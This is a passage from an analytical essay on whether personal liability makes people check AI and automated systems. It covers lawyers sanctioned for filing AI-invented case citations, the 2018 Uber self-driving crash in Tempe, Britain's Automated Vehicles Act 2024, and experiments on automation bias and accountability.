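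According to HealthDay, each Nolla prescription will still carry a clinician's name, even though no person writes it. A pharmacist normally takes a doctor's name to mean that the doctor considered the patient and had something to lose by being careless. After the first 100 patients, most Nolla prescriptions will reach the pharmacy before any doctor has reviewed them. Once monthly spot checks begin, doctors may never review most of them.

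## Lawyers who sign filings with invented citations

Since 2023, hundreds of lawyers have cited nonexistent cases in court filings, usually because an AI chatbot made them up. Lawyers and judges call these inventions *hallucinations*. If personal liability ever makes people check an AI's work, it should do so when a lawyer signs a court filing. The lawyer's name is on the document, the duty to stand behind it is decades old, and the opposing side has a strong incentive to expose mistakes. A citation (the name of an earlier case and where to find it) also takes only a few minutes to look up.

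### What the signature certifies

In US federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Its opening provision, quoted in Richmond's *Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (2025), requires at least one lawyer in the case to personally sign every pleading and written motion. By presenting the document, a lawyer certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", she believes existing law supports her arguments or that she has a serious argument for changing it. Before 1983, lawyers only had to read the document and believe there were good grounds for it, but an amendment that year required them to investigate.

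The standard for lawyers who sign filings is closer to the British reasonable-steps test than to the near-strict liability of US certifying officers. A lawyer must look up every case she cites, but if she reads the cases and misjudges what they mean, she has usually still complied. In 1989 the US Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility as "personal, nondelegable", and since 1993 the signer's firm has normally had to share it.

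England relies mainly on professional codes. Barristers, who argue cases in court, must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court. Solicitors, who deal with clients and prepare cases, may only make points that are properly arguable, and they remain accountable for work that others do for them. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) applied these duties to the use of AI, so lawyers must check AI research against an authoritative source, such as an official database of judgments, even if somebody else did the research.

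### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases on a point of federal law he didn't know well, and it invented several. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in the court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed that the research was sound.

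Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca and Schwartz didn't withdraw the filing. When Judge Kevin Castel ordered them to produce the cases, LoDuca swore an affidavit attaching excerpts that ChatGPT had written. He had also obtained extra time by falsely claiming to be on holiday. Schwartz didn't admit using ChatGPT until 25 May.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023), the judge found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He held them and their firm jointly liable for a single $5,000 penalty and ordered the two lawyers to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel held that signing without any inquiry was itself bad faith, but he also wrote that things would have looked very different if the lawyers had admitted early what they had done. The penalty was therefore partly for the cover-up, and a lawyer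 reading the decision could have concluded that a careless signature followed by a quick apology would bring a smaller penalty.

### Ayinde v Haringey

Frederick Ayinde went to court because Haringey, a London council, had not given him temporary housing. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted and signed his grounds of claim, which cited five cases that didn't exist. Nobody has established who or what invented them. Forey denied using AI tools for her research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were.

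The High Court thought Forey had either included the fake citations deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and her supervisors might also have been at fault, but it warned that its decision was not a precedent.

An earlier judge had ordered Forey and Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had hired her for the case, to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court referred Forey and the charity's chief executive, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, to their regulators. Amadigwe's staff did not routinely check barristers' citations, and he had responded poorly when the council questioned Forey's.

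The court dealt with a second case in the same judgment. Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million and had done legal research himself, partly with AI. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, used the research in a witness statement without checking it. A court assistant listed 45 citations from the papers in the case, and 18 were to cases that didn't exist. One fake decision bore the name of the judge handling the application.

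The court referred Hussain to his regulator but found no basis for contempt, because he had believed the cases were real. A lawyer who honestly believes a cited case is real isn't in contempt, even if she never checked it. The threat of prison for contempt therefore gives lawyers a stronger reason not to lie than to check their citations.

The court also told heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that lawyers comply with their duties when they use AI. At future hearings of this kind, the profession can expect judges to ask whether its leaders have done so.

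### Johnson v. Dunn

In May 2025, lawyers at the large American firm Butler Snow were defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. William Cranford drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford corrected the grammar, then signed and filed the motions. He later told the court that he didn't normally check citations his supervisors had added. William Lunsford, who led the group, allowed his name to appear on both motions, though he hadn't read the first and had only skimmed the second.

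In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, Johnson's lawyers found five false citations in the other side's motions. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three of the opposing lawyers, Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases, and to every lawyer at their firm. She did not sanction two junior colleagues whose names were on the motions but who had played no part in them.

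Rule 11 didn't cover these motions because it excludes disputes over *discovery*, the exchange of evidence before trial. So Manasco had to use the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. She decided that checking nothing met that test.

Manasco released Butler Snow without penalty. Since June 2023, the firm had warned its lawyers about AI and required them to get written permission before using it for research and to fully check the results. This policy helped protect the firm, though it hadn't stopped Reeves. The firm also asked for leniency because real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco refused, saying this was pure luck and that leniency would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of the law to use AI without checking it.

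### Trusting a colleague who trusted a machine

None of these signers, except perhaps Forey, seems to have deliberately decided to trust AI. LoDuca trusted an old colleague, Cranford trusted his boss and Hussain trusted his client. The arrangement at Butler Snow resembled sub-certification, in which executives rely on their subordinates' signatures, except that the junior lawyer relied on his seniors.

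Cranford's trust had probably worked well for him until then. Lunsford explained that the citations he and Reeves added usually came from earlier briefs. A lawyer who copies from an old brief may misread a case, but the case will usually exist. Butler Snow later paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, dating back to April 2023, from cases involving the five lawyers named on the motions. Morgan Lewis found no other invented citations. The lawyers in the group could go two years without checking each other's citations and file no invented cases, until Reeves began taking some citations from ChatGPT.

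Cranford didn't know that the chance of error had jumped, which is a different failure from deciding that a check isn't worth the time. Checking would have been a tiny burden compared with the penalty. A note from Reeves saying "these came from ChatGPT" might have alerted him to the risk, whereas a heavier penalty wouldn't have.

Reeves knew where the citations came from and knew the firm's rules, whereas JFMIP's payment clerks hadn't known they were liable. His conduct is therefore better evidence that a lawyer may not check citations even under a serious threat to his career.

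### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about such errors. It has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases worldwide |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 129 |
| 10 July 2025 | 206 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

These totals come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, MPR News (2025), the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the legal data company Vaquill (2026). The total grew by about four cases a day between July 2025 and June 2026, and has grown by about five a day since then.

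Of the 1,492 American cases Vaquill counts, 885 (59%) involve people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involve lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026. If that pace continues, the total for 2026 will be about 465.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, along with a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It doesn't cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Some of its 2,184 entries record only a warning, so the total is not the number of times courts have punished someone.

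### Why the count isn't an error rate

Nobody knows how often lawyers who use AI file invented citations, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. If American lawyers had made 100,000 such filings so far in 2026, the 361 known cases would be one in 277, or about one in 27,700 if they had made 10 million.

The number of bad filings is uncertain too. Charlotin told NPR, the American public radio network, that he suspected there were many more than he had found. A fake citation may go uncounted if the opponent doesn't look it up, or if the judge ignores it without mentioning it in a decision.

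Courts and opponents have also become better at spotting the problem. In 2023, Castel called the fake cases in *Mata* unprecedented, and just over 12 weeks passed between the filing and Schwartz's admission. In 2025, Johnson's lawyers suspected AI straight away, and Butler Snow's lawyers admitted using it 12 days after filing the first motion. Software can now search for invented citations, and Charlotin offers one such tool.

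The known American cases involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If lawyers made five times as many AI-assisted filings in 2025, and courts were three times as likely to expose each bad one, that would explain the whole increase even if lawyers checked exactly as carefully as before. Both of these figures are invented, and given the true ones, lawyers' checking could as easily have improved as declined.

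### Have heavier penalties worked?

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison expected the headlines about *Mata* to deter other lawyers, but he later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). Manasco drew a stronger conclusion, writing that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite." But the cases a judge sees involve only the lawyers whom the threat failed to deter, so her list can't show how many others read about *Mata* and started checking their citations.

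EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* describes *Johnson v. Dunn* as a critical escalation in penalties. The number of American cases has kept rising since that decision, but the use of AI has probably risen too, and some later decisions concern filings that predate it. No study appears to have compared lawyers' behaviour before and after a court imposed a heavy penalty.

Most penalties have also stayed fairly light. Among the American cases that involved lawyers and a sum of money, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, including orders to pay opponents' fees. The database records a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 cases. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Four months earlier, another appeals court had imposed only a $2,500 penalty. Lawyers who follow these decisions might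 not expect the treatment Manasco gave Reeves.

The risk of losing clients may not add much to the threat of punishment for lawyers who sign filings with invented citations. At the hearing in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a representative of Alabama's attorney general said that Lunsford was still the office's preferred lawyer.

EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* questions whether severe public penalties are the right response, since courts also need to be fair and to encourage responsible use of AI. The concern is reasonable in a case like Cranford's, since he didn't know AI was involved. But he had signed to confirm something he could have checked in minutes, so he had more control than a doctor who receives a sepsis score she can't test.

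Courts often reduce the penalty for lawyers who admit their mistake quickly. A quick admission spares the opponent and the judge from wasting more time on a fake case. But a smaller penalty also gives lawyers less reason to check citations before filing, so a court that wants them to check can't let an apology cancel the whole penalty.

### What firms changed

Butler Snow's permission rule nearly banned ChatGPT for research, and a senior partner broke it. A ban on public chatbots would also not prevent errors from products made for lawyers. In one 2026 case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates include wrong statements about real cases as well as invented cases, and newer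 tools may do better.

After the scandal, Butler Snow promised more training and a check before every filing that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. It also accepted that it had to tell junior lawyers clearly that they must verify whatever they sign, even if a partner wrote it. Haringey Law Centre now requires its staff to check every citation from a barrister. LoDuca and Schwartz's firm arranged training on AI and bought better access to a legal database, which addressed one reason Schwartz had turned to ChatGPT.

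These rules are more promising than a ban because they apply wherever a citation came from. But software can do only part of the checking. A program that looks up each case would have caught the 18 non-existent ones in Al-Haroun's papers and passed the other 27, many of which didn't contain the quoted words or support the argument. Someone also has to read the source to catch mistakes like Forey's claim that the law *required* the council to house Ayinde during a review, when the statute only *permits* it to.

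A second reader can help only if the firm tells her what to check. Lunsford looked less closely at the second motion because Reeves had already reviewed it. With several names on the document, each lawyer could assume that another had checked it.

### Did liability fail, or do most signers check?

Liability didn't stop a steady stream of lawyers from filing invented cases, even under conditions that should have made it an effective deterrent. It hasn't kept lawyers from using AI for research either. The known cases are still compatible with nearly all lawyers checking the AI-assisted work they sign and a few hundred a year failing to.

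People without lawyers bring only about a quarter of civil cases in US federal courts but account for 59% of the American entries, which also include state cases. This gives some support to the more favourable view. Lawyers may make fewer of these mistakes because they fear losing their licences, but they also have training and access to legal databases, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference liability explains.

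Each year, courts could find out more by checking a random sample of 1,000 filings signed by lawyers. Software could look up every citation, and a clerk could examine those it failed to find. If none of the sampled filings cited an invented case, the rate among all such filings would probably be below 0.3%. To learn how often lawyers fail to check AI output, the court would also have to ask the lawyers whether AI was used in each filing, and some might not know.

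## The operator of Uber's test car and who took the blame

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, Uber's self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was supervising the car. Unlike a lawyer, who can look up a citation at any time before filing, she had only a few seconds to correct the car's mistake and couldn't know in advance when they would come. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to a crime, but prosecutors never charged Uber.

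### What the software detected

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. As NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains, Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own driving software, radar, cameras and a laser scanner. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first picked up Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software's classification of her then changed repeatedly:

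| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Staying still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Staying still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

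Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, which it needed to predict the object's path. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a stationary object or as traffic in the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the hazard wasn't real or the operator took over. The software didn't alert the operator during that second. Uber had also capped how hard the software could brake. If braking at that limit couldn't prevent a collision, the software would only slow the car gently and sound an alarm. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

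The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In the simulation, Volvo's system started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software detected the emergency. Much of the difference in outcome therefore came from what Uber allowed its software to do next. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

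### What Vasquez could have prevented

Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Nothing blocked the view, and the streetlights gave enough light.

Uber banned operators from using phones and told them to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and their foot above the brake. A camera inside recorded Vasquez looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, nearly 11 minutes, including once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it, too late to stop the car.

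It is less certain what she was looking at. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said in court that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on a second phone on her knee. The video doesn't show which phone she was looking at, and no trial tested the lawyers' account. If their account was true, a program that Uber's employees used for work had helped to distract her, but she still wasn't watching the road.

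People struggle to keep watching a machine that nearly always works. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB cites research showing that people miss more of an automated system's failures when failures are rare, a problem known as *automation complacency*. That doesn't excuse Vasquez for looking away for 26 seconds at 45 mph, but Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop paying attention.

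### What Uber could have prevented

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, so that Uber could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, still used two people. A second person might have noticed Herzberg and would have noticed the operator's phone.

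If a second operator cost $25 an hour and each of the 40 cars in Tempe ran for 10 hours a day, removing the second operators would have saved Uber $10,000 a day. Threatening the remaining operator with prison wouldn't have changed that calculation, because she didn't decide how many people sat in the car.

Uber could also have made more use of the cameras it already had. Its managers checked the videos only occasionally, usually after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017. If her earlier trips were like the last one, a supervisor who checked five random moments would have had an 87% chance of catching her looking down at least once. Operators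 sometimes had to glance at the tablet, but that would not easily explain the 23 times she looked down in the last three minutes.

The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing on public roads. Arizona didn't require either. Under an order that the governor signed 17 days before the crash, a company had to send the state a written statement about safety and legal compliance only if it tested cars with nobody inside. Because Vasquez was in the car, Uber didn't have to send one, even though it had done little to make sure she was paying attention.

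After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also changed its software to keep track of an object's earlier positions and to account for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber could therefore fix the problem in several ways, though some took months of engineering.

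### One prosecution

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they asked Sheila Polk, the county attorney in neighbouring Yavapai County, to decide whether to charge the company. In a letter, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether she thought that Uber's conduct was lawful or that she couldn't prove a crime. She also doubted that the video of the collision showed what someone in the driver's seat would have seen, and recommended that an expert analyse it.

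Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. The television station KTNV reports that the charge carried at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The court could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

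At the sentencing, NHPR reports, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had given her a second job when it removed the other operator, though that job needed little attention and she wasn't doing it when the car hit Herzberg. Her lawyer argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber had put her in the car alone. Both had a good point, but the court only had to decide how to punish Vasquez.

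The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight. The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to another report in Fortune (2019). But no manager was charged over the decision to use one operator or to switch off Volvo's braking. Under a system like the one for British bank executives, a named manager would have been accountable for the test programme, and a regulator could have asked what that manager had done to replace the second person.

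### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Since at least 2016, two years before the crash, Elish had been developing the idea of the moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone harms the operator to protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve was closed. They reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Many accounts blamed operator error, though the control panel had misled the operators.

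Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. One pilot then pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew failed to recover. Elish argues that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them when flying was hardest. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the airline and the manufacturer had shaped the conditions in which they made them.

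Vasquez is a weaker example than the people in either case, because she had a clear view of the road and could brake at any moment. She didn't misread a confusing instrument or lack the skill to respond.

The idea better fits what happened to Uber. The criminal case went no further than Vasquez, although the company had made several of the decisions that left a pedestrian's life depending on one person's attention. She deserved some of the blame, but she was the only person a court punished. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues more broadly that many current approaches to AI safety shift responsibility onto front-line developers and users.

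One way to assign blame is to ask whether a typical operator from the same team would have been watching the road. If so, most of the blame belongs to Vasquez. If many would have been looking down, Uber had designed a job that people couldn't be trusted to do, and punishing one of them would do little to protect other pedestrians. The 18 operators who broke the phone rule suggest that she wasn't unique, but Uber never checked enough videos to show how common her behaviour was.

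### Experiments on who gets the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made mistakes, as Vasquez and the software did in Tempe, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame.

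Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found something similar in office work. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had done something harmful, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no sign of which member was at fault. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI. Participants rated one human member's responsibility on a 100-point scale.

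Ratings were 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI. In the first study, participants who imagined being on the team gave themselves an average of 48 points with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. The pattern also appeared when they judged someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to a belief that an AI has less freedom to choose what it does. That belief is reasonable, but it could equally be a reason to blame the people who built the AI or decided to use it. The researchers didn't preregister the studies, and no participant judged a real colleague or risked a real penalty.

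Observers can also misjudge how much an operator contributed. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), one member of each pair of participants made decisions with help from an automated system while the other watched. The study compared two systems with different capabilities, and the observers didn't take enough account of those capabilities when they judged how responsible the operator was. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may therefore blame people who were right to trust a good system. The operators were biased too, and tended to attribute bad results to the system more than to their own limitations.

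An overseer's own sense of responsibility depends on having a choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI let each participant choose from six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. The researchers made the drone crash in the last round, whatever the participant did.

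After the simulated crash, participants who had been left with one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who felt about equally responsible. The participants with one action also made better decisions, because in the earlier rounds the AI always left them the correct one. They therefore performed best while contributing least to the result. Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how carefully they would work if a crash could kill someone.

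Together, these results suggest a danger for an employee whose job is to approve whatever an AI proposes. Colleagues may hold her more responsible because her partner is a machine, while she feels less responsible because she has no real choice. The experiments don't show that the court treated Vasquez unfairly. She had a real choice, and the judge had detailed evidence that participants in such studies don't get.

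### Britain excuses the person in the driving seat

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road so they can step in immediately. The government's safety standard must be at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. While the system is on, the person in the driving seat is a *user-in-charge*, who can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, including speeding or dangerous driving. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and take over when the car signals, but the car has to give them enough time to do so, whereas the alarm in Uber's car gave Vasquez 0.2 seconds.

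Each authorised car must have a company, called an *authorised self-driving entity*, that is responsible for keeping it safe and legal. If the car breaks traffic law, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the car's authorisation. Under an earlier law, a crash victim can claim from the car's insurer without first proving that the software was defective.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because her car needed constant monitoring. A safety driver in a British trial can still be prosecuted for careless or dangerous driving. Under the Act, a car that depends on someone watching it cannot be called self-driving, a rule meant to keep ordinary motorists out of her position.

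The Act requires a company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it gives the government. If safety information is false or missing, that individual can be prosecuted as well as the company. The individual can go to prison for up to two years, or up to 14 if the offence is connected with a death or serious injury. Having taken reasonable precautions is a defence. As with the American rule that makes chief executives certify their company's accounts, the individual answers for what the company discloses, not for everything it does.

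Motorists can't use the protection yet. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme in place in the second half of 2027 and would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

### What changes when the nearest human is excused

The main advantage of the British approach is that it puts pressure on the organisation that can correct a mistake in every car. Punishing Vasquez could make other operators more attentive, but it couldn't change how the software tracked pedestrians. Excusing the user also makes it harder for a company to present an inattentive person as a safety measure. People who don't fear prosecution may also be more willing to tell investigators what happened.

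Excusing the user from blame would mean losing a backup. Suppose that people who watch the road catch 60% of a car's dangerous mistakes (an invented figure). If they stop watching, the software has to make 60% fewer of those mistakes for the roads to stay as safe, so it must be two and a half times as reliable. Excusing the user before the software has improved that much would be fairer, but it would put more pedestrians at risk.

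Excusing the user can also leave nobody facing personal punishment for a death. Britain can prosecute a company for corporate manslaughter if its senior management organised its activities in a grossly negligent way, but that offence applies only to organisations. The nominated individual can be punished in only some cases. If a company truthfully told the government that it had switched off a backup braking system, she would commit no offence under the Act's rules on information. The government would have to notice the danger and refuse to authorise the car.

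## Experiments on whether accountability makes people check machines

Court records show what Vasquez did, but not what she would have done with a greater risk of prosecution, or none. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by holding some people accountable but not others, then comparing how carefully the two groups check a machine. The accountability in these experiments is mild. In some, participants expect to explain their decisions to a researcher, and in others they stand to gain or lose small sums of money.

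### How much people miss with a machine's help

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They also had to press the right button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

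Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map.

The aid still helped overall. Students with it got 88.67 of the 100 events right, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about 11 more right than the others across the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer across the 12 where it was wrong. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if it was wrong in more than about a fifth of events.

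Skitka's students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, but it was right 94% of the time, so overrating it doesn't explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the link was especially strong for following wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match). If a loss of responsibility causes the errors, restoring it should reduce them. The correlation can't establish that cause, because a student who had stopped watching the gauges might later explain the lapse by saying that watching them was the aid's job.

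Skitka tried several other remedies on 144 students, who all had the aid. Some worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some had been told they must verify the aid's instructions. None of this significantly reduced either kind of error. Only teaching students about automation bias and how to avoid it helped. Students taught this way followed 2.59 wrong instructions out of six on average, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

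The order to verify failed, which is discouraging for laws that simply tell people to check. The result for pairs is less discouraging, because the second student had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments. By contrast, when Uber still put two people in each test car, one person's only job was to watch the road.

### The experiment behind the usual claim

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), with students doing a similar simulated flight. They told different groups that they would have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their response speed, or how well they followed the moving target. Another group didn't expect to justify anything.

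Students who had to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those who had to justify their speed or their tracking did not. People apparently put their effort into whatever they expect to have to justify. If so, an employer can undo the effect of a legal duty by measuring employees on something else. Cigna's medical directors were legally responsible for medical decisions, but their monthly scorecards showed how many cases they had cleared.

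The researchers also found different causes for the two kinds of error. Students missed unannounced events because their attention lapsed. They followed wrong instructions partly because they didn't take in the contrary evidence and partly because they believed the aid's judgement was better than their own. Accountability could plausibly get people to look at the gauges more often, but looking more often wouldn't help someone who sees the gauge and still believes the machine.

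This experiment's result still appears in policy writing. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) says that knowing more about AI doesn't reliably reduce automation bias, but that making people accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy did. The second claim describes what Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found 25 years earlier, but they studied students in a simulator, at a time when nobody had a chatbot that could argue for its answer.

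### Airline pilots who felt accountable

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports on students and commercial pilots who flew simulated flights with automated aids. In both groups, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers imposed accountability on the pilots, it had no significant effect on their performance.

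Only the imposed accountability was tested in a proper experiment. When researchers decide at random which pilots to hold accountable, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in errors would probably come from the accountability. But the researchers did not assign how accountable pilots felt. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check his instruments because he is conscientious, and a pilot who has just checked everything may be readier to say he felt accountable. In either case, making a careless pilot feel more accountable might change nothing.

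The lack of an effect isn't conclusive either, because a study of only about 25 pilots could have missed a moderate improvement. Besides, pilots already answer for their passengers' safety, so the prospect of explaining themselves to a researcher may have made little difference. The same might be true of doctors and engineers, in which case a new liability rule would change their behaviour less than it would change a student's.

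During one simulated flight, the automation falsely reported an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. An investigator who asks a professional why she accepted a machine's advice may therefore get a sincere account of evidence that didn't exist. A log of what information she opened and when would be more reliable.

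### Being told that you are responsible

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss asked 52 students to identify enemies in a simulated combat task, where a mistake could mean attacking their own side. An automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors only when the researchers had not made them accountable.

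This supports Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, though each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 students if the groups were equal in size. People using an aid that is wrong four times in ten also see frequent reasons to distrust it, while a certifying officer whose system makes one mistake in a thousand payments sees hardly any.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to office work. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, supposedly with AI. For each job the researchers planted three mistakes, which participants could find only by opening an applicant's details. Two applicants had high ratings but lacked an essential qualification, and the dashboard failed to recognise a third applicant's degree.

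One group received only basic instructions. The researchers told a second group that similar systems had made errors, so it was essential to check all relevant information. They told a third group that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

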